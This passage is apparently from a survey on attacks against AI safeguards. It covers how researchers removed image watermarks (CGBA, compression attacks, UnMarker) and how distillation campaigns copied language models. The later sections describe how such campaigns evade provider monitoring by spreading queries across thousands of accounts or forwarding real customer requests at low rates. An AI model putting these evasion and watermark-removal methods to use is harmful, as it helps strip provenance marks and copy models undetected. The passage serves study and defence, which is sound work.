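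### Image watermarks in 2025 and 2026

Gesny and Giboulot compared direct and indirect attacks on the same 200 images. Their direct attack, CGBA, uses about ten queries per round to find the boundary and only two to estimate its direction. With a limit of 2,000 queries, it runs over 160 boundary searches per image, which should give a margin monitor many near-boundary queries to count. The two neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, were far easier to remove this way than Broken Arrows, which took changes more than five times as large to remove from every image.

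Their two indirect attacks never query the detector. One uses the image-rating network described in the previous section. The other repeatedly compresses and rebuilds the image with a neural network until the image reaches a set quality limit. This attack worked better on Broken Arrows because it discards the fine detail that carries the mark. Broken Arrows was still the most secure of the three if the attacker kept the quality above 35 decibels, but Video Seal was more secure below that.

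A substitute trained on the watermark itself needs suitable data. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, point out that earlier attacks of this kind used unmarked images from the same generator, but a company that marks all its output would not release such images. The attack by Hu and colleagues avoids this problem but trains 40 to 100 substitute models. Kassis and Hengartner also expect companies to restrict access to their detectors, which would prevent attackers from using them to label images or search for the boundary.

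Their own attack, UnMarker, needs neither a substitute model nor a detector. They argue that a watermark must be embedded in the strengths of an image's spatial frequencies (how much coarse and fine variation it contains) to survive ordinary editing. UnMarker disturbs these strengths where people are least likely to notice, and also crops the image slightly. It defeated all seven schemes they tested. Watermarks that alter the structure of the picture had resisted earlier attacks, but UnMarker reduced the best detection rate among them to 43%.

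### Copying language models through their services

A chatbot returns text instead of a class, so it has no single decision boundary for an attacker to search or a provider to monitor. To copy its abilities, an attacker collects its answers to many prompts and trains another model on them, which is called distillation. Companies also use distillation legitimately, to make smaller versions of their own models.

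In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its Claude models in this way (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*, reports that Anthropic linked the activity through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies helped confirm the findings.

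*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* summarises other reports from 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic described a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges in three months through over 3,500 accounts. It linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and a US government advisory described attackers whose systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Signals from accounts, network connections and repeated text exposed these campaigns.

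Another campaign in Anthropic's September report would be much harder to recognise from its queries. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day.

A provider could instead slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. Running it in twelve weekly blocks takes almost three months.
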